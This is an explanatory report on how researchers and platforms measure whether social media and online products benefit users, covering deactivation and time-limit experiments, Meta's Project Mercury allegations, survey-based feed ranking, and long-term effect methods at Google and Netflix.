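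The second treatment tested for poor self-control by letting people set daily time limits for their apps, starting the next day, without paying them to do so. Someone who always uses an app exactly as much as she wants has no reason to restrict herself tomorrow, but 78 per cent set limits that constrained their use and kept them to the end of the study. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, and people were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the limits for three weeks.

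The two problems reinforce each other, because giving in today strengthens tomorrow's habit. The researchers therefore used an economic model to estimate long-run use, and found that people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, a 31 per cent reduction, if they had no self-control problems. This estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how they affect demand. It also assumes that the time limits removed self-control problems completely. If they removed only part of the problem, the true share would be higher.

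A company therefore cannot assume that an extra hour of use makes people better off. Suppose a redesign raises average use from 60 to 70 minutes a day. People may enjoy the new version more, or they may find it harder to stop, and the logged minutes would be the same in either case. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, suggest that the two can be distinguished because an enjoyable feature makes people want to allow themselves more use in future, while an addictive one makes them want to restrict it. A company could offer time limits to users of the old and new versions and see which group sets tighter ones.

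But overuse does not show that a product makes people worse off overall. The policy brief estimates that self-control problems on social media cost about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of a single platform's value to its users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. These estimates rely partly on the prices people ask, so the doubts about those prices also apply to them.

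Cutting use had modest effects on wellbeing here too. The payments raised the overall index by 0.09 SD, mainly because people could concentrate better and were less distracted. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

### Meta's own study

Meta ran its own deactivation study in 2020, code-named Project Mercury. The study became public through a lawsuit by American school districts against Meta and other social media companies. The districts' lawyers described it in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025).

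According to Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025), Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. A filing by plaintiffs suing Meta alleges that the company then called off further work and internally blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about it. Carrier Management (2025) reports that a staff member privately insisted the conclusions were valid. The plaintiffs also say that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

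Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. In IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm*, Meta spokesman Andy Stone describes the study as a pilot for a larger project. He says it found only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. According to Fast Company, he said the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects", meaning that people's beliefs had influenced how they felt.

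The filing is one side's account, and most of the internal documents were still not public in July 2026, so outsiders couldn't judge the size of the effects or the quality of the method. In the *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, the judge refused to reject one district's claims before trial, but the ruling does not decide whether the allegations are true.

Stone's objection is reasonable, especially for a study lasting one week. It justifies running a better experiment, but not concluding that Facebook has no effect. Meta took part in a far larger experiment that same year, the election study, which also found that people felt slightly better without Facebook.

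### How far the results can be trusted

No deactivation experiment can fully rule out expectation effects, because people know whether they have left Facebook. They may also give the answers they think the researchers want, though *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* looked for this and found no evidence of it. Participants in that study were about evenly divided beforehand on whether Facebook was good or bad for them, so a shared expectation of feeling better seems unlikely to explain the whole effect. In the 2020 study, everyone left for at least a week, so both groups knew they were in a deactivation experiment. But those who stayed away for six weeks could still have expected to benefit more, and Allcott and colleagues accept that this knowledge may have influenced the answers.

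The experiments also excluded the people least willing to give up the platforms. In 2018, 39 per cent asked for $102 or more to do so, and they were not in the comparison. In the 2020 study, fewer than 1 per cent of the people Meta invited completed the experiment. Weighting the sample can correct for differences in age or politics, but not for unmeasured differences such as how much someone depends on an online support group.

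Quitting for a few weeks may not reveal the effect of years of use. The 2018 text-message results showed no trend in the benefit over the four weeks, but they were too noisy to support a firm conclusion. Companies can track holdout groups for long periods to look for later effects of a product change, but keeping people off an entire social network for years would be much harder. All three studies covered adults, so they can't settle the debate about teenagers.

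Someone who leaves Facebook alone may miss invitations that her friends still send there, but if all her friends left too, they would have to make plans some other way. The policy brief cites work by Bursztyn and colleagues, who found that social media seemed to benefit users when considered in isolation, but that the overall effect was negative once they included the harm to non-users. People may therefore stay on a platform they would prefer didn't exist. An experiment that removes one person at a time could miss most of the gain from everyone leaving. It could also miss losses, since people who leave can still hear news from friends who stayed.

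Facebook opened to whole American college campuses at different times in 2004 and 2005. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used this staggered rollout to find that Facebook worsened students' mental health by 0.085 SD. That is somewhat more than the 2020 estimate for Facebook, but the early site was very different and had no news feed.

The average gains were small, but people's experiences varied. In interviews after the 2018 experiment, one person reported being less stressed and more content, while another, who spent a lot of time alone, felt cut off from people she liked.

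In a 2020 experiment, the gain in wellbeing from leaving Instagram was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations, while the gain from leaving Facebook was concentrated among people aged 35 and over. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the pattern needs confirmation in another experiment. Even if it were confirmed, these group averages could not identify which young women were better off without Instagram.

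## Ranking social media feeds by survey answers

Much of what people see on Facebook depends on how it ranks posts in the feed, and the deactivation experiments couldn't test the effect of ranking separately. The ranking system picks a few dozen posts from the many available, mostly by predicting which ones the user will click, like, comment on or watch.

Ranking a feed by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform longer. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a one-day workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Several platforms had left a random group of users on a feed in date order for months or years, and those users spent much less time there. On Twitter they saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day. But angry and grateful comments both count as engagement, so five of the seven platforms were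 also asking users what they thought of particular posts.

### From a few answers to every post

A ranking system has to score every candidate post for every user, but very few users answer surveys, so platforms train a model to predict the missing answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes this process for Reels, Facebook's short videos.

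Each day Facebook selects some viewing sessions at random and asks one question about a video the person has just seen: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for lower response rates among some kinds of user, then sorts them into two classes, match and no match. It trains a small model to predict the class from features of the video, the user's past behaviour and the main ranking system's predictions, such as the chance of a like. The model can estimate an answer for people who have never seen the survey.

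The estimate goes into the ranking formula alongside the other predictions. Real formulas can have hundreds of terms, but a simple one might be:

score = P(like) + 5 × P(comment) + w × P(worth your time)

P is a predicted probability, and w is the weight the company gives to the survey prediction. Suppose two posts compete for the top of the trainee accountant's feed. One is an argument about parking in a neighbourhood group, which she has a 10 per cent chance of liking and an 8 per cent chance of commenting on. The other is her sister's post about a new job, with chances of 20 and 3 per cent. Without the survey term, the argument scores 0.50 and her sister's post scores 0.35. The survey model gives a 30 per cent chance that she would call the argument worth her time, and a 60 per cent chance for her sister's post. Her sister's post therefore ranks first only if w is above 0.5. For example,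 the argument leads by 0.56 to 0.47 when w is 0.2, and her sister's post leads by 0.95 to 0.80 when w is 1.

Survey answers don't determine what the weight w should be. Companies try different weights on random groups of users and decide which results they prefer. Even a company that only wanted to maximise retention would struggle to choose the weights, because testing many combinations takes many large, long experiments.

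Models only weakly predict how people will rate individual posts. One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, which means they accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation. Such predictions can still be useful because a ranking system chooses from a large pool of posts and only has to be right on average. If a feed showed only the 10 per cent of posts with the highest predicted ratings, their actual ratings would average about 0.35 SD above the pool's average, assuming that predicted and actual ratings follow a normal distribution.

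Meta's model appears to do better than that. Of the videos it classes as a match, 63.2 per cent are matches, compared with 48.3 per cent under the company's earlier rules of thumb. The published accuracy figures imply a correlation of about 0.4 between the model's predictions and the survey answers. They also imply that the old rules were very poor, since classing every video as a mismatch would have been right slightly more often.

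In a test on more than 10 million users, adding the prediction to the ranking raised the number of high survey ratings by 5.4 per cent and cut low ratings by 6.84 per cent. Total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. Users gave the ratings, so the gain isn't just a rise in the model's predictions. But a video that matches someone's interests can still keep them up too late.

### Facebook from 2018 to 2020

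In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", chiefly exchanges between friends and family. It measured these interactions by counting comments, reshares and reactions, so the new score was still based on engagement. Facebook used surveys to check whether users were better off.

The effects were small, according to results that Cunningham and colleagues collected from leaked internal documents. Compared with a holdout group, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 per cent. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. If the two groups were about equal in size, a survey that large could have detected an effect of roughly 0.02 SD, about a third of what people gained by leaving Facebook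 in the 2020 experiment. So the new ranking probably had little effect on users' average wellbeing in either direction. But comparing the groups would miss any effect that reached both, such as publishers writing angrier posts because the ranking rewards comments.

Facebook also asked users whether particular posts were worth their time. In a 15-day test in 2020, it ranked political posts by users' predicted answers, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. The question wasn't about accuracy, so the posts people consider worth their time seem to overlap with those fact-checkers consider true.

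A third survey asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. In *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, a *New York Times* report, Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) write that users were more likely to judge a post "bad for the world" if it had reached a large audience, which alarmed some employees. They add that a team trained a model to predict which posts users would judge this way and used it to move those posts down the feed.

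The first version demoted the posts strongly. People saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker demotion on a larger set of posts. More of the objectionable posts stayed in the feed, but visits and time spent did not fall. Facebook approved the weaker version.

Facebook used the survey model to improve the feed, and in effect treated visits as the guardrail metric. A company that put users' judgements first might have accepted any loss of visits that people didn't regret. A Facebook spokesman told the newspaper that the company never decides on a change to the feed solely because of its effect on time spent, and that the employees who had spoken to reporters had no say in such decisions.

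It is also unclear whether the strong demotion would have reduced visits to Facebook in the long run. In another experiment, the company removed some of the quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, viewing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active. Similarly, when YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. A company that relies on a short test can therefore reject a change that would have increased use later, which is one reason companies try to forecast later outcomes from early signals.

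### What Twitter users said they wanted

Outside researchers can't change a platform's ranking, but they can ask users to rate the results. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each one came from.

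Overall, people wanted to see the tweets the engagement ranking picked slightly more than the latest ones, by 0.06 SD. But they wanted the political tweets it picked less than the latest ones, by 0.18 SD, and the people who wrote those tweets sounded much angrier, by 0.75 SD. Tweets from the engagement ranking also made people feel worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site, so time spent and stated preference diverged for politics.

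The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less hostility between political camps than the engagement feed, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in the engagement feed. People apparently dislike hostility mainly when it is aimed at their own side, so a feed that follows their stated wishes could become both more pleasant and more one-sided.

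This side effect may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply without making the feed more one-sided. They also had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, whereas a platform could search more widely for civil posts by opponents. But the third feed used people's actual answers, and a platform would have to rely on predictions. If these correlated at only 0.2 with the answers, the improvement would be much smaller.

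### How use can rise while benefit falls

A company that cares only about its users' happiness can still mistake heavy use for a sign that they want more. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach.

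Their mathematical model splits each user into an impulsive self and a considered self. If the post on the screen tempts the impulsive self enough, the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, the considered self decides whether to stay. The considered self also decides whether to open the app, knowing how visits tend to go. The model treats the considered self's benefit as the user's real benefit.

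A visit has two phases. At first the user sees posts that they want, n of them on average. Each is worth v, where 1 is the value of spending the same time on something else, so the user gains v − 1 per post. Then the user has had enough, but keeps scrolling until a post fails to tempt them. If each post is tempting with probability p, this adds m = p/(1 − p) posts on average. These are worth nothing to the user and cost 1 each in lost time. In total:

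posts seen = n + m

benefit = n × (v − 1) − m

The table shows four versions of a feed in which each wanted post is worth 1.5.

| Feed | Posts wanted (n) | Extra posts (m) | Posts seen | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 7 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| More tempting | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.5 |
| More tempting still | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The company can observe only the number of posts seen. Two of the new feeds raise that number from 5 to 7, but one makes the user better off and the other removes most of the benefit. In the most tempting feed, a visit would have a benefit of −0.5, so the considered self stops opening the app. The company would see use climb steadily and then drop to zero, as when a heavy user suddenly deletes an account.

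Even without temptation, people can spend more time on a product without benefiting more. For example, a series of long instructional videos can keep people watching longer than one short video that answers their question. But when no post is very tempting and all are about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such a feed to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

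Even a small survey can help a company find out which kind of feed it has. The company can ask a sample of users after a visit whether they were happy with how they spent the time, and compare their answers with the length of the visit. If longer visits leave people more satisfied, the company can keep optimising with its plentiful engagement data. If satisfaction rises at first and then falls, the posts are probably valuable but too hard to put down, and the company could offer users ways to limit their use. It could also estimate m by asking people how long they wanted to stay and subtracting that from how long they stayed. It shouldn't simply minimise this number, since people who never open the app have no regretted use.

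Ranking by survey answers only works if the answers reflect people's considered preferences. Someone interrupted halfway through a binge may rate the current video on impulse, so the timing of the question matters. In the model, which also leaves out habit, using the app today doesn't make it harder to resist tomorrow, but the experiment that paid people to cut their use found signs that it does.

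### Whether ranking can change wellbeing

What people report about a feed is much easier to change than what they report about their lives. According to Cunningham and colleagues, even large changes to ranking usually move broad measures such as wellbeing and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Narrower aims are more realistic. One platform said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but found it hard to raise teenagers' general wellbeing. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of feeling worse by comparison with others fell by 2 per cent, but general wellbeing did not change.

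Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings with a browser extension, which did not require the platforms' cooperation. They recruited 9,386 people in the United States to use the extension, which rearranged, removed or added posts on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. Participants did not know which ranking they had, so their expectations are less likely to have biased the results than in the deactivation experiments. The rankings used language models to find posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning. Surveys measured the outcomes, but the rankings did not use predictions of users' survey answers.

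Together the five rankings reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations but had no detectable effect on wellbeing. The study could only just detect the change in hostility, so it could have missed an effect on wellbeing of the same size. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones.

People liked the new feeds slightly less. An index of their experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 SD, mostly because of two of the rankings. One of these added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum. It reduced hostility by 0.044 SD, more than any other ranking, but worsened people's reported experiences by 0.068 SD. A platform that ranked by satisfaction surveys alone would probably have rejected it. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage reduced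 hostility almost as much, without significantly worsening people's experiences.

Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms don't always have to choose between engagement and a better outcome for society. All these changes are small, but on X at least, the existing ranking evidently had not maximized time spent.

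### Surveys chosen to predict return

Meta's recent work uses surveys mainly to improve retention. *Retentive Relevance*, a paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta for a 2026 conference, compares three questions that the company asked users in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025: whether a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The third question received 63,708 answers.

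The survey question about returning best predicted whether people would come back the next day. The researchers included a model of the answers in the ranking, and in a 14-day test, retention, engagement and measures of content quality all improved. This adds public evidence that survey models can be linked to retention. The workshop participants had said privately that some were, but they knew of no clear public proof.

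But Meta selected this question because it predicts use, and use is a poor guide to benefit. Someone who can't stop watching videos of arguments might truthfully answer that they are very likely to return for more. Average answers to this question and to the one about time well spent correlated at 0.63, so the two overlap considerably but aren't interchangeable. Where the answers differ, optimising for this question could bring people back for things they don't think are worth their time.

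### Objections to surveys

People who answer surveys differ from those who ignore them. Bakhshi and colleagues estimated each user's chance of responding from age, region and past activity, and gave more weight to answers from the kinds of people who rarely respond. But if lonely people skip surveys more often than others of the same age, region and activity, the model will still learn too little from them. Engagement data are also biased, because a small share of users produces most of the likes and comments. Because the company chooses at random whom to survey, organised groups can't easily flood a survey as they can flood a post with reactions.

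People may also give answers that flatter the platform or themselves. Workshop participants found it hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube has therefore used a scale with four favourable options out of five, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding". Platforms also ask indirect questions, such as whether a post would make people angry rather than whether it made the user angry, and the two questions can get considerably different answers.

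A company that tests different wordings can find a question that people answer candidly, but it can also choose one that gives the result it wants. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey served more to justify demoting posts the company already considered harmful than to discover what users wanted, though the feed may have been better as a result.

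Surveys are also rare, because people who see too many stop answering. *Beyond Engagement*, a report on a 2020 workshop held by the non-profit Partnership on AI, points out that voluntary surveys reveal little about how one person's views change over time. Direct controls over feeds would avoid the need for surveys, but only 1 or 2 per cent of users use them. The report suggests paying a panel of users to answer a question every day, so that a system could learn what makes their answers improve over weeks. Stray and Hadfield's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* (2023) announced a similar experiment with Meta, in which Facebook's ranking would respond to volunteers' feedback over several months.

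A panel could also answer questions about a whole visit or a whole week, which would reveal problems that questions about single posts miss. For example, ten posts about the same scandal may each be worth reading but together make a poor feed.

It is harder to judge how ranking by survey answers affects use. It reduced visits in Facebook's strong demotion test but increased engagement on Reels. Companies mostly launch and publicise changes that don't reduce use, so the successes they report probably understate how much such ranking typically reduces it. Survey answers add the most information when they conflict with engagement data, but a company that drops every change that reduces visits will rarely act on those answers.

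The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) accepts predicted survey answers as a reasonable way to rank feeds when users' explicit choices aren't available. But it suggests that outsiders should also survey users about regret and loss of self-control. In its Reels test, Meta measured success with the same kind of survey question whose answers it had trained its model to predict. An independent survey of regret would be a stronger test, because Meta wouldn't choose the wording and couldn't as easily tune its ranking to the answers.

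## How Google and Netflix measure effects that appear late

Gains within sessions, like those in the Claude conversations, can hide a fall in someone's average mood even as they use a product more. Suppose the trainee accountant's ordinary mood is 6.0 out of 10 when she starts using the chatbot, and falls by 0.05 points a week. Each session raises her mood by one point for one of her 16 waking hours. She starts with one session a day and has three a day by week 20.

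| Week | Mood outside sessions | Sessions a day | Gain per session | Average mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 6.06 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 5.63 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 3 | 1.0 | 5.19 |

Each session adds only a sixteenth of a point to the day's average. After 20 weeks, every session still shows a gain of 1.0 and her total daily gain has tripled, but her average mood has fallen from 6.06 to 5.19. A company that measured only the change in mood during sessions would think the chatbot was helping her three times as much as before.

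The company would detect the fall from 6.0 to 5.0 if it asked her at random moments outside sessions. With many users, it would also need to keep asking the same people (a fixed cohort), because the average among each week's chatbot users changes as people join and leave.

To find out whether the chatbot caused the fall, the company would need a holdout group of users chosen at random to go without the chatbot. Suppose the mood of everyone who uses the chatbot follows the same path as the trainee's, ending at 5.19. If average mood in the holdout group stayed at 6.0, the chatbot lowered mood by 0.81 points. If the holdout group also fell to 5.0, perhaps because of a hard winter, the chatbot raised mood by 0.19 points.

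### Why ratings after a session mislead

In this example, the trainee's mood just after a session falls from 7.0 to 6.0. A company that recorded the level as well as the gain would have some warning if her ratings were accurate, though they may not be.

According to the peak-end rule, people tend to judge a past experience by its most intense moment and its end, and to give little weight to how long it lasted. In one trial of an experiment by Kahneman and his colleagues, people held a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for another half-minute while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. Similarly, a chatbot that ends a tedious hour with warm praise may get a good rating for the whole hour.

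People also adapt, so early ratings can overstate a feature's lasting value. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. In one of its examples, a test at Pinterest, badges raised the number of daily users by 7 per cent at first but by only 2.5 per cent later. Adaptation can also make a product seem more helpful than it is. Once the trainee is used to talking to the chatbot every evening, she may feel worse before each session than she did before she ever used it. Part of the gain from each session would then be relief from missing the chatbot.

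The trainee's standards can also shift. After a bad few months, she may give a 7 to an evening she would have rated a 6 in spring. Her ratings after sessions would then stay at 7 while her mood fell by a point. The same shift would distort her answers to questions asked at random moments, so the company should add questions that leave less room for interpretation, such as how long she slept and whether she phoned anyone.

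Finally, unhappy users may leave and no longer be counted in the average. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users. Half rate their lives at 7 and half at 5, for an average of 6.0. Over six months, everyone's rating falls by half a point, and 400 of the less happy users stop using the chatbot. A survey inside the app now reaches 500 people at 6.5 and 100 at 4.5. Their average is 6.17, so wellbeing seems to have risen even though it fell for everyone. A survey of the original 1,000 users would give the correct average of 5.5.

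Random assignment doesn't remove this bias if the company compares only the people who stay. Two groups that were alike at the start may lose different kinds of people. This could also have happened between the two surveys in Anthropic's panel. Short tests include too many heavy users and miss anyone who doesn't open the product during the test, a related problem that Sigerson and colleagues call activity bias.

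### What Google's users learned about advertisements

Google has studied late effects in its search advertising. An extra advertisement on a results page brings in clicks immediately, but if it is bad, people may learn to ignore future advertisements. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) calls this ads blindness and the opposite, a growing willingness to click, ads sightedness.

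A longer test doesn't by itself show what people have learned. Suppose one group sees more advertisements than another for three months, and the extra clicks dwindle. People may have learned to ignore the advertisements, or a change of season or an update to Google's systems may have altered the immediate effect of showing more of them. Hohnhold and colleagues found that even small changes like these could hide the learned effect, and that statistical models couldn't reliably correct for them.

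Google's researchers separated late effects from immediate ones by adding a post-period. After the test ended, both groups saw the same advertisements again, so the immediate effect disappeared. If the groups still clicked at different rates, the difference had to come from what they saw during the test. The researchers also showed both groups the same advertisements before the test to check that they behaved alike.

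For example, suppose the extra advertisements raise clicks by 4 per cent at first. In the post-period, when both groups see identical pages, the people who saw the extra advertisements click 6 per cent less often than the others. If Google kept the extra advertisements, it could expect about 1.04 × 0.94 = 0.98 times its original clicks, a loss of about 2 per cent.

A post-period gives no results until the test is over, which can take months. Google therefore added another group that saw the new version for only one day. It picked a new group each day from a large pool of people who otherwise saw the old version. Each day, the one-day group and the long-term group saw the same kind of advertisements, so a difference in their clicks showed what the long-term group had learned so far. Google calls this a cookie-day experiment because it identified people by cookies, small files stored in the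 browser. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments on this kind of learning at LinkedIn, designed to follow how members' behaviour changed over time with different advertisements in their feeds.

Google tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of its advertisements. In each case people's tendency to click moved towards a new stable level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Curves with the same learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. Such a curve has the form:

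learned change after t days = final change × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

Here h is the half-life, the time it takes for half the change to happen. With a half-life of 30 days, a two-week test would capture only 28 per cent of the final change, and a 90-day test would capture 88 per cent. Participants in the 2026 workshop estimated a half-life of about a month for the effect of new ranking on how many people use a social network each day.

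The conference paper *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) traces blindness and sightedness to the quality of the advertisements people had previously seen or clicked. The Google researchers measured quality by how relevant an advertisement was and how good a page it led to. Google could then use these early measurements to predict what people would learn. But each data point for the model came from a study that usually took about three months, so the researchers had very few. They also found changes to page design much harder to model.

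Google used the results to change its products. In 2011 it altered the formula that ranks advertisements to give more weight to people's satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business. But they measured learning by people's willingness to click on advertisements. More clicking suggests the advertisements had become more useful or less annoying, but it doesn't show that people were happier.

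Three months may also be too short. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) treats advertising as something people accept in exchange for free content, and studies their response to it in a long experiment on the internet radio service Pandora. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months.

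### How often early results have the wrong sign

Most companies can't run every test for a year. The largest platforms run more than 10,000 experiments each year, and most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less. A long test leaves some users without an improvement or with a worse version, and engineers have to maintain both versions until it ends.

Some companies instead hold a group of users back from many changes at once. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, explains that platforms such as Facebook use these holdout groups to measure the cumulative effect of many experiments. He used Facebook's holdout group to study how advertising affects its users. A holdout group doesn't show which changes were responsible for the effect. The product also keeps changing during the experiment, so a difference after a year reflects a series of versions rather than the latest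 one.

Participants at the 2026 workshop largely agreed that early and late effects rarely have opposite signs. Researchers at Microsoft, for instance, couldn't find any experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the other direction. Participants thought published work exaggerates how often reversals happen, because reversals make more interesting stories.

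But the known reversals are concentrated in a few areas, including changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games, and pricing. When Facebook sent people only relevant notifications, they spent less time on the platform than the control group at first, but more after a year. Microsoft deliberately gave some Bing users worse search results. These users worked harder to refine their searches to complete the same task, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A company that wanted to improve wellbeing would probably make many changes to content quality, so it should worry about reversals more than the overall figures suggest.

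The evidence that reversals are rare is also incomplete. Teams usually stop a test early if the results are very bad, so few long experiments show whether such results would have reversed. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. The participants also compared early and late business outcomes, such as the number of daily users, rather than wellbeing.

### The surrogate index

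When waiting for a late outcome would take too long, researchers can try to forecast it from early measurements, called surrogates. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general method. It combines a short experiment, which has only early measurements, with older records of other people that include both early measurements and late outcomes.

1. In the older records, researchers fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the surrogates and from people's characteristics before the experiment. The prediction is the surrogate index.
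2. They use the model to compute the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. They subtract the average index of the control group from that of the group that got the change.

In symbols, Y is the late outcome, S the surrogates and X the earlier characteristics:

index = E(Y | S, X)

estimated effect = average index with the change − average index without it

E(Y | S, X) is the average outcome among people with the same surrogates and characteristics. Suppose a company wants to know how a new version of its product will affect the number of days people use it in month six. In its older records, each extra day of use in the first week predicts 2 extra days in month six, and each extra task completed predicts 0.5 days. The new version raises first-week use by 0.10 days but lowers completed tasks by 0.10. The estimated effect is a gain of 2 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15 days.

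The estimate is correct only under three assumptions. The first is that nothing unmeasured influenced who got the change, which random assignment guarantees. The second, surrogacy, is that the change affects the late outcome only through the surrogates, and that no hidden factor influences both the surrogates and the late outcome. The third, comparability, is that the surrogates predict the late outcome in the experiment just as they did in the older records. The researchers can't test surrogacy or comparability with these data, because they don't observe both the change and the late outcome for anyone.

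Athey and colleagues therefore tested the method on an experiment with known results. In the 1980s, California randomly assigned welfare recipients to a job programme. In Riverside County, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers set aside the later Riverside data and tried to recover this figure from the first few quarters. Their older records covered 13,725 people in three other places. They compared the index with a naive forecast, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

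| Quarters of data used | Naive forecast (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme worked best early on, so the naive forecast was much too high for years. The index missed most of the effect when it used only one quarter of data, but it was close to the true figure with six quarters, which is far longer than most product tests. The six-quarter estimate was also more precise than one based on the full results, because it excluded later ups and downs unrelated to the programme.

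*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* tested the method more broadly, on nine long trials in development economics, and found that it underestimated positive effects by 0.05 SD on average. An error of this size may be acceptable when the effects are large. But leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by only 0.060 SD in the 2020 experiment, so a similar error could hide most of a typical effect on wellbeing.

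### Netflix's test on 200 experiments

Netflix had enough past experiments to check whether forecasts would have led to the right decisions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, examined 1,098 new versions of the company's personalisation algorithms. They used the first 14 days of data to forecast each version's effect over 63 days, then compared the forecast with the measured effect. Their surrogates were the outcome's own early daily values, known as autosurrogates.

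The two methods reached the same statistical conclusion about 95 per cent of the time. Much of that agreement was easy to achieve, because about 79 per cent of the 63-day results were not statistically significant. Always predicting "no clear effect" would have been right that often without any data.

The figures for successful versions are more informative. Suppose the 63-day results would justify launching 100 versions. The forecasts would identify 65 of them and miss 35. About 17 other versions selected using the forecasts would not show a significant gain over 63 days, but no version selected this way turned out to be significantly harmful.

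Zhang and colleagues argue that Netflix would still gain from shorter tests. It would need about 53 per cent more two-week tests than two-month tests to find as many good versions, but it could run up to four times as many. This assumes that extra tests cost little and that Netflix has enough equally good ideas to test. Missing some improvements to recommendations is also a smaller problem than missing harm to users. Even a two-month test can't detect effects that take longer to appear.

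Revenue forecasts have worked over longer periods. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared surrogate estimates with actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, the researchers couldn't distinguish the two. By contrast, a policy chosen to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not do detectably better than the company's existing policy.

Netflix has since looked for better early metrics. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) describes how Netflix used 123 past tests to estimate how much it would have gained in total by launching products according to different rules. A new combination of early metrics did better than the one Netflix had been using, so Netflix adopted the new one and had computed it for 257 tests by the time of the paper.

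Past experiments can suggest a false link between early and late effects. Chance may put slightly keener users in one group, which raises both early and later use in that group. Across many small experiments, the two effects will then seem related even if none of the changes did anything. One solution is to split the users in each experiment randomly in two, then measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other, so that the same chance difference can't affect both.

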